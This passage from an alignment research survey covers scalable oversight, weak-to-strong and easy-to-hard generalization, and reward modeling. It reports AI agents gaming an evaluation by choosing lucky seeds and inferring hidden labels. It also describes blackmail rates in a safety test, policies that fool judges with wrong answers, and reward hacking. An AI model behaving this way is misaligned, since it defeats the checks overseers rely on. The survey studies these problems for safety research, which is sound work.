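Two studies suggest that updating can also reduce the number of judgments needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as each new batch of comparisons arrived, and chose comparisons that would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched the results of ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000. They expect a million comparisons to match a billion with ordinary training, but this is an extrapolation. The method changed several things at once, so updating may account for only part of the gain.

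In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two tasks that an expert can judge well but only rarely. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. A copy of each model served as the proxy reward model. The expert wrote detailed assessments of some outputs, the researchers used them to update the proxy, and training continued until the next update.

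They measured each method's success by how much of the improvement from full expert supervision it achieved. Full supervision used on the order of 100,000 expert assessments.

| Proxy reward model | Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 39% | 8% |
| New instructions in the prompt | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer assessments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Retrained on assessments | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |

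Retraining the proxy thus gave Haiku the full benefit of expert supervision with a tenth of the assessments, while rewriting the proxy's instructions did no better than leaving them unchanged. The expert's written reasons seem to have been essential. When the researchers trained Qwen's proxy only on the expert's scores, the policy began to over-optimize within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained only on the written feedback did as well as one trained on both.

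Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse. In the experiments with prompts, they therefore had the expert score a sample of outputs every 50 steps and stopped when the scores began to fall.

The expert in these experiments was itself a language model, Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans and Opus 4.1 for the stories. Human experts may be less consistent and would be slower. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. They also measured success by the same expert's scores, so a plan that exploited a weakness in the expert's judgment would have counted as an improvement.

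## Extending objectives to cases people cannot judge

The methods in the last section all need a reviewer, mentor or expert who can judge an output when asked. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code and people can't reliably tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run.

If an objective covers only cases people have judged, the developer can forbid work that people cannot judge, but this rules out many of the tasks where a system more capable than people would be most useful. The developer can instead allow the work and leave the value of its output undefined, but then the system's behavior depends on the incidental effects of training on other cases. Collecting human ratings anyway doesn't solve the problem, because people would reward, for example, code that looks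 right even when it is wrong.

Extrapolation could do better than any of these. Suppose people are right about 95% of easy outputs but only 55% of hard ones. A reward model that learned from the easy judgments and was right about 75% of hard outputs would be more accurate on the hard outputs than the people who trained it. The case for extrapolation therefore depends on whether a model's accuracy can fall more slowly than people's as outputs get harder to judge, and on whether anyone could verify that it had.

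### Training evaluators on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this with competition mathematics. They used solutions to problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a hard solution can be checked step by step, so they expected an evaluator to generalize better than the model that writes the solutions. They proceeded as follows:

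1. Train a generator on solutions to easy problems.
2. Train an evaluator to predict whether each step of an easy solution is correct.
3. Have the generator write many solutions to a hard problem, and add up the evaluator's scores for each final answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest total.

A weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If two solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 and 0.3, and one gives 15 and scores 0.9, a majority vote returns 12 and a weighted vote returns 15. Weighted votes beat majority votes, and by more on hard problems. Returning the highest-scoring solution did worse, and Sun and colleagues suspect over-optimization was the cause.

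They also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters and two sources of training solutions.

| Source of solutions | Stage | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | After | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | Before | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | After | 53.8% | 16.0% |

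The best of these models solved 34.0% of all the problems, slightly more than the previous best of 33.0%, which came from training on every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. Of the test's roughly 260 hard problems, the models solved about seven more in one case and three more in the other. With a different training algorithm, adding hard questions that only the evaluator could score lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The voting results are therefore better evidence for easy-to-hard generalization than the reinforcement learning results.

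*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) was also encouraging. A language model given a few third-grade problems in its prompt did almost as well on college problems as one given college problems.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) later found much weaker generalization. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question is for such models. The estimates came from the Rasch model, in which a language model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability σ(θ − β). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a language model and a question in place of two responses. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned models on one group at a time.

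Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On one broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring groups, but their performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. Part of the disagreement comes from what "hard" means. Measures of human difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to difficulty for models, with a highest correlation of 0.56. Developers who collect human judgments need generalization from cases people find easy to cases people find hard. The cases people find easy may include many that are hard for the model, which would make this extrapolation less demanding than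 the one Kordi and colleagues tested.

How well a model generalizes also depends on the training method. Kordi and colleagues only fine-tuned models on correct answers and never trained an evaluator. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on 802 small graph problems got better at larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning helped most, although accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

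### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Sometimes people can label hard cases, but unreliably. Burns and colleagues imitated this situation by using a small language model in place of the human judges. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

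$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

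Student models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperform that supervisor. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues improved on this by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

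The results were much worse for reward modeling, the task closest to this report's subject. Students trained to predict which chatbot response people prefer usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. This helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modeling.

A student can beat its supervisor if it already has the relevant concept from pretraining and the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified model. The explanation also suggests that the method should fail when the supervisor's errors follow a pattern the student can learn, because more labels will teach the student that pattern. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large distillation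 experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

Unfamiliar cases are another difficulty. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then had them label photographs corrupted in various ways, such as by blur or noise. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, a stronger model trained on these labels did worse than its weak supervisor. Human judges would be in a similar position to the weak classifiers if a new policy produced outputs unlike any they had seen.

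Jeon and colleagues improved the results by using several weak supervisors. Their method first trains the student on cases where all the supervisors agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight as training continues. The student usually came to rely most on the best supervisor, without seeing any correct labels. But the method can't correct errors that all the supervisors make. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network to identify trustworthy weak labels from a model's internal activations.

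The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

One of the agents' methods estimates how often the weak labels are wrong in different kinds of cases, then combines each label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak label favors B, and weak labels in that kind of case are right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A are (0.8 × 0.3) to (0.2 × 0.7), or a probability of about 63%, so the method chooses A despite the label. If the strong model had given A only a 55%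 chance, the result would be 34%, and the method would keep the label.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 55% case. The researchers suspect they drew out those preferences badly, because they asked the model only to choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first.

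### Reward models that reason before judging

Generative reward models write their verdicts as text, often after comparing the responses in writing. This could help with unfamiliar cases because the model can apply general knowledge to the details, whereas a conventional reward model has to produce a number directly from its features.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a reward model on human comparisons. The model wrote several lines of reasoning about each pair, and training favored those that ended in the human judges' verdict. It was about as accurate as a conventional reward model on comparisons like those in training, at roughly 74%, and more accurate than the conventional model on a different benchmark.

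*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to comparisons that nobody had judged. The researchers first trained a separate model to write a justification for a given verdict. The reward model then predicted verdicts for 500,000 unjudged pairs at a time, the justification model wrote justifications for them, and the reward model learned from both the verdicts and the justifications. The researchers repeated this three times. The table shows the accuracy of three reward models with 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same judged pairs.

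| Reward model | Chat | Math | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 70.2% | 78.3% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Generative, without the new training | 74.8% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| GRAM-R² | 76.0% | 89.8% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The new training added 8.7 points in math but only 1.2 in chat. Reasoning evidently helps most where a chain of steps can show that an answer is wrong, which is less often possible in chat.

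A model that reasons in words can still reach a verdict for the wrong reasons. Both methods count a justification as good if it leads to a given verdict, so when that verdict is wrong, the model learns to justify it. Wang and colleagues take a majority vote over repeated predictions and discard verdicts with low confidence, but a consistent and confident error would get through both steps. The GSM8K experiment with several language-model evaluators showed that a policy can also learn to write wrong answers that such judges accept.

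### Written principles with reasons

A developer can also explain the judgments instead of adding more of them. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document that describes how they should behave and why. It includes some firm rules, but most of it sets out considerations for the model to weigh. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself, and to find the best action in situations that rules don't cover.

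When examples fit more than one objective, explaining the reason behind them can determine how a model generalizes. Anthropic showed this with two copies of a model. Before the usual fine-tuning, each copy learned from documents about a different written specification. One specification attributed certain cheese preferences to the value of affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. Both copies then trained on an identical set of cheese preferences, and each went on to apply the value in its own specification to other subjects. The cheese preferences alone, like the levels in CoinRun, did not specify which objective the model should learn.

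Training on examples alone can give a false impression of success. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in one of its safety tests. The model misbehaved less often in that test but no less often in separate automated audits. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved its behavior more broadly, though they looked nothing like the tests. Examples of good behavior alone reduced the rate of blackmail in the test from 22% to 15%, while the same examples with added reasoning about values reduced it to 3%.

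These results show that reasons can influence extrapolation, but the developer still depends on how the model interprets them. "Be honest" and "say what a careful reader would accept as honest" are consistent with most of the same examples, and a model that had learned the second could still discuss the first fluently. A document also can't settle a question its writers never resolved, such as how to weigh two of its values when both are at stake and no example shows which matters more.

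### Judging the assumptions behind an answer

Paul Christiano proposed in 2020 that people should judge the assumptions a system uses to extrapolate, since these may be easier to judge than the outputs. Beth Barnes gave a fuller account in 2021 under the name imitative generalization.

In Barnes's example, a system has to identify dog breeds. Every husky in the labeled photos is standing on snow, but the system will also see huskies on grass. Ordinary training could produce the rule "snow means husky." Imitative generalization instead searches for a text z that people find plausible and that helps them predict the labels:

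$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big].$$

P_H(z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the labels. P_H(y|x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for photo x if they believed the text. A good z might be "huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves." People then use it to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate those labels. People have already used z to extrapolate from snow to grass, so the model doesn't have to.

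Suppose people give the description of the breed a probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in a million. If both predict the labels equally well, the description remains 10,000 times more probable. But if the snow rule gives each of 1,000 correct labels a probability of 0.99 and the description gives each 0.98, the labels favor the snow rule by a factor of about 26,000, which makes it the more probable of the two. A large judged set can therefore outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. A text could avoid this problem by describing the breed and also mentioning that these particular huskies were photographed on snow. It would predict the labels just as well as the snow rule without implying that huskies are always on snow.

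For a plan to make a new drug, z might contain thousands of claims about chemistry, many of which people could check separately even if they couldn't judge the plan. However, some of the knowledge in a large neural network may be impossible to write down, and a text that included everything relevant could be too long for anyone to read. Christiano and Barnes suggest that AI assistants could help people evaluate long texts. The search also optimizes a human judgment, P_H(z), so it could find assumptions that are persuasive but false, which would be reward hacking through assumptions instead of outputs.

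### Keeping several meanings and asking

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation proposal starts from the observation that a concept can split when circumstances change. For instance, in CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" became separate goals only when the coin moved.

A system using concept extrapolation would use unlabeled new levels to find different goals that all fit the old rewards. It could train two scoring models to agree on the judged cases and disagree as much as possible on the new ones. It would then ask a person which goal is right, or act to satisfy both until it gets an answer. Inverse reward design also keeps several possible rewards, but concept extrapolation uses the new cases to find which distinctions matter. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent built on this idea went for the coin without any reward information from the new levels.

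It can be easy to say which goal is intended even when the work is too hard to judge. Suppose two goals fit all the judgments of a system's code: "write code that does what the user asked" and "write code that passes the reviewers' checks." A million-line program that nobody can assess may meet the second goal but not the first. The same is true of a ten-line program with a bug that the usual checks miss, but there a person can see the bug and say which goal is the intended one.

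Armstrong's approach works only if the system considers the intended goal, and if the goal someone picks in the easy case keeps the same meaning in the hard one. "What the user asked" may become ambiguous again when the system designs something the user never imagined. The approach would then require another question, and eventually there may be no easy case that distinguishes the remaining meanings.

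### When nobody has the answers

In almost every experiment above, the researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from the system. The main objection to extrapolation is that success under those conditions may not carry over to questions nobody can check. Researchers choose test problems with clear answers, but the problems where developers would most need extrapolation may not have clear answers.

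Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied methods that learn to tell true statements from false ones using either no labels or labels for much easier statements. They made the test data less tidy in three ways, and no method performed reliably under any of these changes.

- **Something more noticeable than truth.** When the prompt for a math problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In a set of statements by politicians and others, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked which were factually correct.
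- **Few bad examples.** When at least 99% of the unlabeled computer commands were safe, most methods were poor at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. The exception was a method trained only on easy labels. With a model of 70 billion parameters, it ranked a safe command above a malicious one 87% of the time. With 8 billion parameters, the figure was 67%.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. Every method was almost as confident about the political claims as about the math.

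The third result matters most here, because a system that can't detect when a question has no settled answer will keep extrapolating when it should stop. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures could go unnoticed, because developers who use one of these methods for lack of correct labels also lack the labels that would reveal its mistakes. But the study covered only prompting and simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, not fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods. The mixture of math and politics was also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge.

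One reply from supporters of extrapolation is that a strong model has already learned the concepts people have in mind, so a few easy judgments are enough to indicate the right one. This is plausible for common concepts such as correct arithmetic, but it fails for idiosyncratic ones. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A method that searches for the labels most coherent according to a model did no better than chance at predicting that person's choices. The politics result suggests that even a common concept can be missed in favor of a more noticeable one.

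Researchers can also test an extrapolation method on many subjects where they have the answers but the supervisors don't. If it works on nearly all of them, that is evidence that it will work on the next subject. The evidence is weaker if researchers developed the method on the same tests. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study could submit predictions and see their scores as often as they liked. Some picked lucky random seeds, and some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. The agents' best method carried over to new math and coding data, but another worked only on the math. Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

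A third reply is that people can check many answers later. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and bad code eventually crashes. In the low-stakes setting, developers can therefore extrapolate the objective first and correct it when results arrive. This is probably the most convincing reply for ordinary work, but it doesn't help much with irreversible actions or harms that nobody would ever notice.

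### The intended standard or the judges' approval

A model that learned the intended standard and a model that learned what judges approve give the same answers wherever the judges are right. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter needs cases where the judges were wrong and someone else has the correct answer.

Suppose judges label 1,000 test cases and get 200 wrong. One model has learned the intended standard imperfectly and is right 80% of the time, both on the cases the judges got right and on those they got wrong. Another model copies the judges' labels exactly.

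| Model | Correct where judges are right | Correct where judges are wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended standard | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 80% | 68% |
| Judges' approval | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 100% |

The usual test of a reward model, agreement with held-out human judgments, would favor the second model. We can distinguish the two models by the 200 mistakes but not by accuracy.

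Burns and colleagues measured this. With ordinary fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. The added confidence term reduced the copying. In a few of the most successful cases, the students, like the first model in the table, matched the correct answers better than they matched the labels they had trained on. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

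That trend may not continue when people are the judges. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may not already have a way to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior very well. Human errors could therefore be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments. Pretraining text also contains many correct human answers, which may have made the intended standard unusually easy to find. A better test would use mistakes that people actually make, such as those of reviewers who are rushed or see only part of the evidence.

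An experimenter can also change what the judges see while keeping the behavior the same. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled raters because they saw it from one camera angle. Suppose a reward model gets full information about the hand's position and a note listing the camera views raters will have. If the model learned to recognize grasping, its score shouldn't depend on the note, but if it learned to predict approval, its score should fall when the note lists a second camera that would show the hand isn't holding the object. The reward-seeking study applied similar reasoning to policies by changing their beliefs about what a grader rewards.

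Passing such tests on many kinds of known mistakes would be good evidence that a model had learned the intended standard, especially if its developers had not trained it on similar tests. But the tests would cover only mistakes that someone had discovered. If the judges and the experimenters all share an error, the experimenters will treat it as the correct answer when they score the test.
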